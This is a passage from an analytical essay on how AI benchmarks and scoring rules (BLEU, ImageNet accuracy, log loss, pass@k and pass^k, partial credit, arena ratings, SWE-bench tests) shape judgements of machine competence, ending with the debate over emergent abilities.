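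Another programme manager, Charles Wayne, organised the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program based on rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how probable different sequences of sounds and words are. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly, and the following year, when five more teams took part, its kind of model won easily. Counting correct words had settled an argument that years of debate had not, although everyone knew the measure was crude, since it ignores how much each word matters to the meaning.

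Some researchers complained that the tests made them feel as if they were back in first grade, but they were soon testing their own systems as often as every hour. Some laboratories even joined the contests without DARPA funding. The linguist Mark Liberman, whom Campolo quotes, compared the cycle of training and testing to gambling and called it addictive. Machine learning researchers also acquired the habit of testing through an online collection of datasets that people could use to compare their algorithms. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) credits a graduate student, David Aha, with putting the collection online.

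The researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed placed the change in their own field later, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field had become too big to rely on personal reputation. One also blamed Anthony Tether, who became director of DARPA in 2001 and wanted metrics every year. Some interviewees regretted the loss of funding for risky ideas that didn't do well in tests straight away, while others thought scores had helped researchers exchange ideas and abandon elegant theories that didn't work.

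### BLEU

Translation is harder to score than speech recognition because a sentence can have many good translations. For decades, evaluators had asked people to rate how faithful and readable a translation was, which was slow and expensive. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed an automatic substitute that counts how many short word sequences a system's translation shares with one or more professional translations.

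BLEU considers sequences of one, two, three and four words. For each length *n*, the precision pₙ is the proportion of the system's sequences that also occur in a reference translation. A sequence can't earn credit more often than it occurs in the reference, so there is no advantage in repeating "the". The four precisions are then combined:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B is a penalty for translations that are too short. If the translation has *c* words and the reference has *r*, B is e^(1 − *r*/*c*) when *c* is less than *r*, and 1 otherwise.

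Suppose the French sentence is "Il pleuvait des cordes quand nous avons quitté la maison", and the reference translation is "It was raining heavily when we left the house". One system produces a good paraphrase of the reference, while another matches it almost exactly but writes "horse" instead of "house".

| Matching sequences | "It was pouring when we set off from home" | "It was raining heavily when we left the horse" |
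|---|---|---|
| One word | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Two words | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Three words | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Four words | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0.86 |

The paraphrase scores zero because a zero for any length makes the product zero. Even "It was raining heavily", which leaves out half the sentence, would get 0.29.

This is a little unfair to BLEU. Its inventors meant it for whole test sets, where matches are added up over many sentences before the formula is applied, so zeros are rare. They also allowed for several references, which gives a paraphrase more chances to match. When they tested it on translations by three machines and two people, its scores agreed closely with those of human judges. But Jo and Wilson's objection to averaging applies here too, since a system that sticks to stock phrases will still have an advantage over one that habitually paraphrases. *Re-evaluating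 the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) reported that in a NIST evaluation of translation from Arabic, the system that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

Researchers continued to use BLEU. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers published between 2010 and 2020, almost all of which reported BLEU scores. A growing number relied only on differences in BLEU, without human evaluation or statistical significance testing. Many also copied rival systems' scores from earlier papers without checking that they were comparable. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 metrics that they claimed were better than BLEU, but hardly anyone else adopted them.

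So BLEU had become the accepted proof that one system translated better than another, but it's less clear that researchers had come to define good translation as a high BLEU score. The 108 alternative metrics suggest that they hadn't, because anyone who held that definition would have no reason to look for a better metric. A researcher may also report BLEU just because reviewers expect it.

### ImageNet

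Benchmarks had their most famous effect in image recognition. ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million labelled pictures, and from 2010 its creators ran an annual contest in which programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. The best error rate in the first two years was 25.8 percent, and nobody entered a deep neural network (a program made of many layers of simple units, which training adjusts). In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet cut the error rate to 16.4 percent, about ten points better than the runner-up. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

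According to Koch and Peterson, AlexNet's design closely resembled that of a network Yann LeCun had built in 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000. Its makers could train it because they used graphics processors, chips designed for video games. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) notes that most machine learning researchers had considered deep networks impractical and theoretically inelegant. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that researchers might have taken many more years to change their minds without a striking result on a benchmark they understood. Nobody can test this claim, but it fits how quickly the entries changed.

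In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision contests with deep networks in the year and a half before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, but those wins had much less effect. Dotan and Milli attribute the difference to ImageNet's size. The 2010 ImageNet contest had about 1.46 million pictures, while its better established rival, PASCAL VOC, had fewer than 20,000 in 20 categories. People therefore took a general lesson from AlexNet's victory, that they could make progress by using more data and more computing power.

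Dotan and Milli argue that the ImageNet contest could not establish by itself that deep learning was better. One method may work best with few examples to learn from and another with many, so the winner depends on how much data the organisers provide. A score that counts only correct answers also leaves out how much data and electricity a method needs. Researchers who took ImageNet as decisive were treating these requirements as irrelevant, perhaps without noticing.

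That choice has political consequences. Methods that need enormous computing power favour the companies that can afford it, and they use a lot of energy. Methods that need enormous datasets encourage the collection of personal information. Dotan and Milli conclude that the rise of deep learning was not simply a matter of objective progress. On their account, even someone who wants only the most accurate classifier, and can pay for it, is making a value judgement when they treat the ImageNet results as decisive.

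Their account also complicates the idea that metrics shape conceptions of competence, because in this case the systems also influenced the evaluation. Researchers were already scoring systems by accuracy before 2012. Afterwards, the amount of data and computing power they considered normal changed because one kind of system had done so well.

### A narrower field

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks eventually made AI research narrower. In most sciences, researchers judge a new idea by several criteria, such as how well it explains things, how simple it is and whether it fits other theories. Benchmarks led AI researchers to use only one, predictive accuracy. This was productive at first, because researchers who disagreed about other things could still compare their systems. But when a paper needs a record score to get published, the safest plan is to slightly change the system that holds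 the record.

For evidence, they searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018 for five approaches to machine learning. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while the numbers for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the rapidly growing field fell. They also noticed that tables of final scores had largely replaced learning curves, which show how accuracy improves with the number of training examples and therefore which methods learn well from few.

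The publication figures show that researchers moved to deep learning, but they would also have done so if it were simply the better method. Koch and Peterson's history also suggests that benchmarks alone were not enough to narrow the field. For about 25 years after DARPA's first contest, decision trees, neural networks and several other kinds of model competed on benchmarks, and each was popular at times. The field began to narrow when graphics processors and huge datasets became available, which neural networks could use much better than their rivals could. Technology companies then had the money and the commercial reasons to build larger neural networks. Koch and Peterson accept all this, and say that benchmarks allowed these other causes to have such a large effect.

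### From records to capabilities

Campolo is more interested in how benchmarks affect researchers' sense of time. In the eighteenth century, people wrote of the "present state of the art" in subjects such as navigation, meaning what the art had achieved so far. In machine learning the phrase, usually shortened to SOTA, refers to the system at the top of a ranking. The past then looks like a series of record holders, and people expect the future to bring more of them. When scores get close to the maximum, researchers make a harder benchmark and the series continues.

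Campolo offers this as a hypothesis for others to develop and doesn't test it. If he is right, researchers have come to judge a system's competence relative to other systems. A translation system that gets 30 percent of sentences right is state of the art if its best rival gets 25 percent, even though a human translator with that record would be considered incompetent.

Until recently, developers built an AI system to do one job, such as transcribing speech, and tested it on that job, so they knew which ability they were trying to rank. Grill argues in *Constructing Capabilities* that this changed with systems such as ChatGPT, which companies presented as suitable for almost anything. Researchers began looking for tasks that these systems could do, and each new test seemed to reveal another "capability". Google, for example, reported its Gemini model's "general" capability as a score on multiple-choice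 questions in 57 subjects.

Grill thinks task names encourage this. A program may be trained to sort photographs of posed faces as human labellers do. Researchers call the task "emotion recognition", and soon people say the program recognises emotions. Grill would prefer "expression classification", and suggests calling accuracy "test agreement" in public, since it measures how often a system's answers agree with those in a particular dataset.

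The faces example shows how a claim can grow without new evidence. But Grill's broader account relies on public documents and the companies' commercial interests, and it doesn't establish that tests led people to talk about capabilities. Once a single system can translate, write programs and answer questions about law, people need a word for what it can do, whether or not they learned about it from tests.

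### Hardt's defence

Some critics want to get rid of the scores. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2024) argue that the tables of results in computational linguistics are irrelevant to knowledge and bad for the environment and equality. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt agrees with many of the usual criticisms of benchmarks, but disagrees that we learn nothing from them. He explains his view in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems article that introduces a book of the same name.

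According to Hardt, benchmarks worked when they shouldn't have. Statisticians recommend locking test data away, because someone who tries enough systems on the same items will eventually find one that scores well by luck. Machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet and reused it repeatedly. Yet the systems that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets too. Popular models rank in much the same order even on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks.

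In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether model designs would keep their ImageNet ranking on a dataset that was just as large but drastically different in other ways. They trained the main designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, and the ranking was exactly the same. Accuracy figures, however, often change a great deal from one dataset to the next. Hardt concludes that the useful product of a benchmark is the ranking. A benchmark can identify the better system even if its scores don't show how good that system is.

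This is strong evidence against the view that ImageNet's winners had only learned the peculiarities of ImageNet, but it doesn't rebut Dotan and Milli's argument. ImageNot has as much data as ImageNet, so it reproduces the condition that they say favours deep learning, and the designs tested on it were all developed for ImageNet.

Hardt also doubts that rankings of language models are as dependable. Developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and a weaker model may score higher than a stronger one because it has seen more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same examples of the task before testing them. On benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding some weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the best ones.

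### Did the scores supply the concept?

Gigerenzer's cases suggested three tests of whether a concept was borrowed from a tool, based on timing, borrowed features and neglected forerunners. The evidence on timing is mixed. Long after benchmarks had become routine, the deep learning researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that AI systems "are defined by what they can do", and that researchers need benchmarks to find this out. But the idea of defining AI by what it can do is older than benchmarks. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of whether one could pass for a person in conversation. DARPA's managers wanted programs that transcribed speech before they decided how to count the errors, so their idea of competence guided their choice of metric. Translators' employers and evaluators of machine translation also cared about faithfulness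 and readability well before BLEU.

The features that ideas of competence borrowed from benchmarks are more persuasive evidence of the benchmarks' influence. Judging machines by what they do doesn't require using a single number or ignoring how much data a machine needed, and it doesn't imply that an ability can be finished. A benchmark has a maximum score, but understanding language has no maximum. Yet some of the researchers whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed talked of "solving NLP" (natural language processing), and one said that classification was solved by 2020. When asked what this meant, most said that people could solve a dataset but rarely or never the problem behind it. Benchmarks had affected how these researchers talked, but on reflection they still distinguished the score from the ability.

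In 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own. Orr and Kang say that the contest's public rankings shaped the idea of success. This may be true of the contestants, but Netflix never used the program that won in 2009. The program combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix decided that the extra accuracy wasn't worth the engineering effort.

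Some forerunners were neglected, but they don't support the thesis much. Hidden Markov models had been around since the 1960s, and researchers took them seriously only after they won DARPA's contests. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's models, explained the delay more simply by saying that computers had been too slow and digital data too scarce. These models were also methods of recognising speech, not ideas about competence. Highleyman's cards are a closer parallel, since they offered a shared, scored test more than twenty years before DARPA did. Researchers in his own field understood and used them, but the leaders of AI had little reason to adopt a similar test while DARPA was paying for demonstrations.

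Funding therefore explains much about when scores became the standard, though it doesn't explain why researchers without grants joined in or why they tested their systems every hour. Data and computing power explain why deep networks could win in 2012 and not in 1990, but not why one victory convinced so many people who had theoretical reasons for doubt. Those people must already have accepted accuracy on held-out data as the evidence that counts, which is the best sign in the history of AI that a metric influenced judgements of competence. Comparing branches of AI that got the same hardware at the same time but adopted benchmarks at different dates would help separate the causes. Koch and Peterson's publication figures don't allow this comparison because they pool 14 conferences.

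## What does each scoring rule count as competence?

The researchers AlexNet won over had accepted one scoring rule, the proportion of unseen pictures that a program labels correctly. Evaluators of today's AI systems use several others. Under one common rule, a model gets full marks if it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. Under another, it gets partial marks for getting halfway through a job. Two of these rules can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, as scoring by exact wording and scoring by meaning can in the translation example.

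### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy is the simplest rule:

accuracy = number of right answers / number of questions

Scoring by accuracy suggests that competence means knowing the answers, as in a school exam. Every mistake counts the same, so a medical system that confuses two harmless rashes loses as much as one that mistakes a heart attack for indigestion. Accuracy also leaves out how sure the system was, so a lucky guess scores the same as a confident right answer. Unless wrong answers are penalized, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance.

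Many systems can give a probability for each answer, and log loss scores those probabilities. Suppose the question is whether it will rain. Let *h* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the probability that the system gave to rain. Then

log loss = −[h × ln(p) + (1 − h) × ln(1 − p)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to minus the logarithm of whatever probability the system gave to the thing that happened. A probability of 0.99 costs 0.01, one of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one of 0.01 costs 4.61. The evaluator averages these costs over all the questions, and a lower average is better.

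A forecaster can't improve this score by exaggerating. If it rains on 70 percent of days with a certain sky, forecasting 70 percent for all of them brings an average penalty of 0.61. Forecasting 99 percent raises the average to 1.39, because the penalty on dry days is so large, and a noncommittal 50 percent brings 0.69. Under this rule, competence includes judging how likely one is to be right.

Suppose two models answer ten yes/no questions. The first gives a probability of 0.6 to the right answer every time. If we take the more probable answer as its choice, its accuracy is 100 percent, and its log loss is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. The second gives 0.99 to the right answer on nine questions and 0.01 on the tenth, so its accuracy is 90 percent and its log loss is 0.47. The first model has the better accuracy, but the second has the better log loss. Judged by accuracy, the first model knows everything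 on the test, yet its log loss is only slightly better than the 0.69 it would get by giving every answer a probability of 0.5.

If the second model had given the right answer to the tenth question a probability of 0.005 instead of 0.01, its log loss would have risen to 0.54, and it would have lost by both rules. Under log loss, one very confident mistake can outweigh nine excellent answers, and giving even one correct answer a probability of zero makes the loss infinite.

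Log loss has another weakness when the answer is a piece of writing. It is calculated from the probability the model gave to each successive word of an existing text, so a model that would have worded the answer differently scores worse, as it does under BLEU.

### One success or no failures

Developers train language models to reduce log loss, so they already have this number when they start testing. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that the loss of their program-writing models fell smoothly as the models got bigger. To find out whether the programs worked, they wrote 164 short programming problems for Codex, an early OpenAI model, and ran its programs against tests. They also used BLEU to compare the programs with reference solutions, and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

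The researchers gave the model several attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt passed. The name of this metric is pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. To estimate it, the evaluator runs the model *n* times on a problem, counts the successes, *c*, and works out

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Suppose a model succeeds in three of five runs, and we want the score for two attempts. There are ten ways to choose two runs from five, and only one of them consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 90 percent. The evaluator then averages over the problems.

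The best version of Codex solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one attempt at each and 77.5 percent with a hundred. The second figure depends on somebody running the tests on all hundred programs and keeping one that passes. When the researchers instead chose the program with the highest average probability per word according to the model, without using the tests, it solved 44.5 percent. Someone using the model to autocomplete code has no such tests, as the researchers point out, and so can't get the 77.5 percent success rate.

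Choosing this rule also affected how they ran the model. A setting called temperature controls how much a model varies its answers. For one of the Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because variety makes at least one success more likely and failed attempts don't lower the score. Failed attempts do cost money in real use, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the cost per success, which includes the cost of failed attempts and of the people who review them.

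So pass@k treats competence as the ability to come up with a solution that somebody else can recognise. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed the opposite rule for AI agents that deal with customers. An airline's agent will get the same kind of request many times, and it has to get it right every time. Their metric, pass^k, is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

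In the five-run example, three of the ten pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 30 percent. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, with simulated shop customers, it succeeded on about 61 percent of tasks in a single attempt but on only about 25 percent in all eight attempts.

The two rules can rank models with the same average in opposite orders. Suppose model X always solves five tasks out of ten and never solves the other five, while model Y has a 50 percent chance on every task. Both average 50 percent. Over five attempts, X scores 50 percent by either rule because it solves the same five tasks every time. Y's expected score is about 97 percent by the first rule, which requires at least one success per task (1 − 0.5⁵), and about 3 percent by the second, which requires success on all five attempts (0.5⁵).

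Real models fall between X and Y. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 14 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, had an average success rate of 51.7 percent. It succeeded at least once on 89.4 percent of the tasks and every time on 10.9 percent. Its results were therefore mixed on about 78 percent, which makes it more like Y. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5 percent and succeeded every time on 47.5 percent of the tasks, so it was more like X. The two models differed by about 15 points in average success rate and 37 points in the share of tasks they completed every time.

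Requiring success on every attempt also hides large differences in success rate. A model that succeeds in 19 attempts out of 20 gets the same zero for that task as one that never succeeds, and a model with a 90 percent chance on every task would score only 12 percent over 20 attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) adds that pass^k is still an average over tasks. An update could make an agent dependable on some tasks and erratic on as many others without changing the score.

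Both formulas also assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. An agent that has already refunded an order can't be tested on the same refund again, so Li and colleagues restored the records to their original state before every attempt.

### Credit for unfinished work

A pass/fail score is less informative for long tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim, which involves following the company's guidelines, finding the receipts in emails and bank records, taking account of a new message that changes the claim, and asking the user about an inconsistency. Under a pass/fail rule, an agent that did nothing and one that only missed a final check would both get zero. The benchmark therefore has an average of about 27 checkpoints per task, and the paper reports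 two scores.

If *sᵢ* is the share of the marks that an agent earns on task *i*, and there are *N* tasks, the scores are as follows, in the form that *RSIAgent* (2026) gives them:

partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

full score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The leading models got these results when they could take several actions at a time:

| Model | Full score (%) | Partial score (%) |
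|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 might seem able to do half of this work to someone who saw only the partial score, but to fail four times out of five to someone who saw only the full score. The order of the models also changes, since GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit but behind it on finished tasks. We shouldn't make too much of this reversal, because the lead on partial credit is tiny and the difference in finished tasks is only five or six.

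The choice of score also affects whether extra computation seems worthwhile. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six times as much text per task as GPT-5.5. Its partial score was only about 10% higher, but it finished over 50% more tasks. None of the models whose results were broken down by task length finished any task that takes people longer than 163 minutes, even though partial scores on those tasks remained high.

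By August 2026 the best scores had hardly changed. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a full score of 21.2 percent and a partial score of 53.3 percent for its largest model. The model is just ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on one score and just behind it on the other, though different teams ran the tests.

Partial credit treats competence as a matter of degree, so progress looks more gradual than it does under pass/fail scoring. But whoever writes the checkpoints decides what counts as half a task. An agent that fills in an expense claim correctly but doesn't submit it might earn most of the marks, even though its user would get no money. A badly chosen checkpoint can also give credit for the wrong thing. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the checker looks only at the places along the way, a driving route will earn the marks.

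An agent might also cause harm while completing its task, for example by uploading a project successfully but exposing a secret key in one of the files. OSWorld 2.0 has separate safety checks for this reason. Li and colleagues instead include unwanted changes in the task score. They give each check a 1 or a 0 and multiply the results, so an agent that alters the wrong customer's record gets zero for the whole task.

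### Winning votes

Nobody can write a complete set of checks for a love poem or a piece of advice. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where users type any question, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for the one they prefer or call it a tie. The researchers chose comparisons over marks because it is hard to get many people to use the same marking scale. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users.

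They turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. According to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, θ, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

The evaluator looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. This is the same as minimising log loss when each vote is treated as a yes/no question.

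Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In an example from *GenAI Arena* (2024), a model rated 1200 should beat one rated 1100 about 64 percent of the time. The original Elo system changes ratings after every contest by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected results. With a constant of 32, the value in *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), the stronger model gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if it loses. Chatbot Arena began with Elo ratings and later switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model, which gives better statistical estimates.

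*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) notes that only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any of the predictions. A 100-point lead therefore shows how often voters prefer one model to another, but not whether either gives good answers. On this view, competence means being preferred to other models. Two models that get every sum wrong could be 100 points apart because one is more polite.

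A model's rating also depends on who votes and what they ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that Bradley-Terry ratings assume that the contests are a representative sample and that a chain of opponents connects every pair of models. *Personalized Benchmarking* calculates separate ratings for each user. This makes sense if people want different things from a model, because a single rating then describes what voters like on average.

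Still, the votes reflect more than taste. Chiang and colleagues found that they agreed well with the judgements of expert raters. Voters who prefer correct answers will raise the rating of a model that gives them, as long as they can tell which answers are correct.

### When the tests are wrong

Every scoring formula requires a way to decide whether each attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues argued for judging programs by tests because human programmers also judge code that way. Two investigations of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, suggest that tests can be both too strict and too lenient.

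SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. Each is a past request to one of the projects, usually to fix a fault, and the model has to change the code to meet it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the change must pass some tests that the old code failed, which show that it solves the problem, and others that the old code passed, which show that it hasn't broken anything else. The model never sees the tests. OpenAI made this set in 2024 by having programmers review 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and remove those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

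They didn't remove them all. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of one solution and so rejected other correct ones. In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for.

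One problem involved a tool that draws diagrams of programs but ignored some of the information in the code. The programmer who originally fixed it had written a new function called "get_annotation", and the tests required a function with that name, which the description didn't mention. A model could fix the tool perfectly and still fail because it chose another name. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three even though the description covered only one.

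OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate of faults in the whole benchmark is probably lower than in this sample. But the faulty problems it found still make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description didn't require. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, so it had apparently learned about the original solution in training. On problems like this, the tests rewarded remembering one programmer's solution and failed models that solved the problem in their own way.

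OpenAI builds some of the models that the benchmark ranks, so it has a reason to blame the tests. But it also made the benchmark, and it published examples that other people can check. It advised developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and the company then audited that benchmark too.

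METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated whether changes that pass the tests are good enough to use. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), it recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 by human programmers, and said whether they would accept each one, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. Most of the AI changes had passed the tests, and the projects had accepted all the human ones.

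The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so that a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would score 50. Even after this correction, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to some because of the code's style and to others because the change broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

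The same study shows that people's scores also depend on the scoring rule. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human changes, but estimated that the changes were, on average, about 90 percent of the way to being acceptable.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

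METR's findings seem to contradict OpenAI's on how often the tests reject valid code. When the maintainers looked at changes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one in only 1 of 27 problems. But this was a small sample, and OpenAI had chosen problems that its model kept failing, where unfair tests are more likely. The tests may rarely reject good code across the whole benchmark but often do so on the problems that separate the best models.

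### Choosing a rule for a purpose

An evaluator can reply that a scoring rule only has to suit what somebody wants to know, and doesn't have to define competence. For repeated attempts, Yao and colleagues think pass@k suits searching for solutions when there is a good way to check them, and pass^k suits work that has to be reliable, such as customer service. A mathematician with software that checks proofs can throw away ninety-nine bad ones, so she should prefer model Y to model X. An airline should prefer X and have a person handle the requests that X can't.

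Accuracy suits a job like reading postcodes, where the system must give one answer each time and all mistakes are about equally serious. A doctor deciding whether to order another scan needs a probability she can rely on, so log loss is a better way to choose her system. Partial credit helps developers see where their agents go wrong, and it may interest a user who expects to finish the job herself. An employer who will use the result without checking it should look at the full score. Votes work well for a wedding speech, since the point is to please people, but are a poor guide to drug doses because most voters can't tell which answer is right.

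This reply also counts against the idea that our concepts of competence come from metrics. Like DARPA's managers, these researchers knew what they wanted before they chose a formula. Chen and colleagues wanted working programs, and Yao and colleagues wanted agents that companies could depend on.

People often see a score without knowing what it was for. A company that needs a customer-service agent and sees only the results for "any of five attempts" will choose Y, which fails half its customers. Choosing the right formula also doesn't help if the tests grade answers incorrectly. METR still considers SWE-bench Verified useful for comparing models, but it warns against the most natural reading of a 60 percent score, which is that the model can resolve 60 percent of the issues in real software projects.

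## Can a change of metric make an ability appear or vanish?

Partial credit makes progress on office tasks look more gradual than pass/fail scoring does. A similar effect is central to a dispute about whether language models suddenly acquire new abilities once they are large enough. Some researchers saw models jump from chance to competence on dozens of tests, and others replied that the scoring caused the jumps.

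### The 2022 curves

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". The general idea came from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in a 1972 essay that large collections of simple parts have properties that nobody could work out from a few of the parts. Wei and colleagues compared the appearance of these abilities in language models to a phase transition, an abrupt change such as water turning to steam.

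The claim was surprising because the log loss of language models falls predictably as training computation increases. Researchers had confirmed this pattern over a more than ten-million-fold range of computation. Scores on particular tasks sometimes followed a quite different pattern.

Wei and colleagues collected published results and plotted scores against the computation used to train each model. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters, then rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

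A flat line at chance level could mislead developers. No GPT-3 model beat chance on Word in Context, a test of what words mean in sentences. GPT-3's developers thought its design might be to blame and suggested training a different kind of model. The 540-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change. If small models' failures are such a poor guide to what large ones can do, a larger model might also acquire a dangerous ability without warning, which is why emergence interested people who work on AI safety.

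Wei and colleagues knew that the metric might be part of the explanation. Exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer matches the correct one, can hide gradual improvement in long answers. When they measured log loss on six of the tasks, it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they considered this an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

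### How exact match produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed the choice of metric as the main explanation for emergent abilities. They argued that the way researchers score answers could explain both why these abilities seem to appear suddenly and why nobody seems able to predict when.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or other short pieces of text. Suppose the right answer is ten tokens long, and the model has the same probability *p* of getting each token right, whatever happens with the others. To earn the mark under exact match, it must get all ten right:

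exact match = p × p × … × p = p¹⁰

expected number of wrong tokens = 10 × (1 − p)

| Probability of getting each token right | Exact match (%) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90 | 0.1 |

Each percentage point added to *p* removes a tenth of a wrong token on average, at every level of skill. The exact-match score rises by only 11 points when *p* goes from 0.50 to 0.80, but by about 80 when *p* goes from 0.80 to 0.99. Someone who sees only exact match will think the model learned almost everything at the end.

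Log loss links *p* to model size, since *p* is e to the power of minus the loss on a token. If the loss falls smoothly as models get bigger, *p* rises smoothly too, but the exact-match score rises steeply.

Two common weaknesses in testing, small test sets and large gaps between model sizes, make the curve look even more abrupt. A model with a *p* of 0.50 gets one answer in a thousand entirely right, so on a test of 100 questions it will score zero about nine times out of ten, and the evaluator will conclude that it can't do the task at all. Developers also train few very large models. Of the four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use, the largest had 175 billion parameters and the next only 6.7 billion. Even gradual improvement between those sizes would appear on a graph as a single leap.

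Multiple-choice tests have a cutoff, since a model usually gets credit only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a question has two options, and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and then to 0.51 as the model gets bigger. Its mark stays at 0 after the first improvement and rises to 1 after the second, smaller one. If the model is near this cutoff on many questions at once, the total score jumps. The Brier score, which for two options is the square of one minus the probability given to the right one, would improve gradually, falling from 0.36 to 0.26 and then to 0.24.

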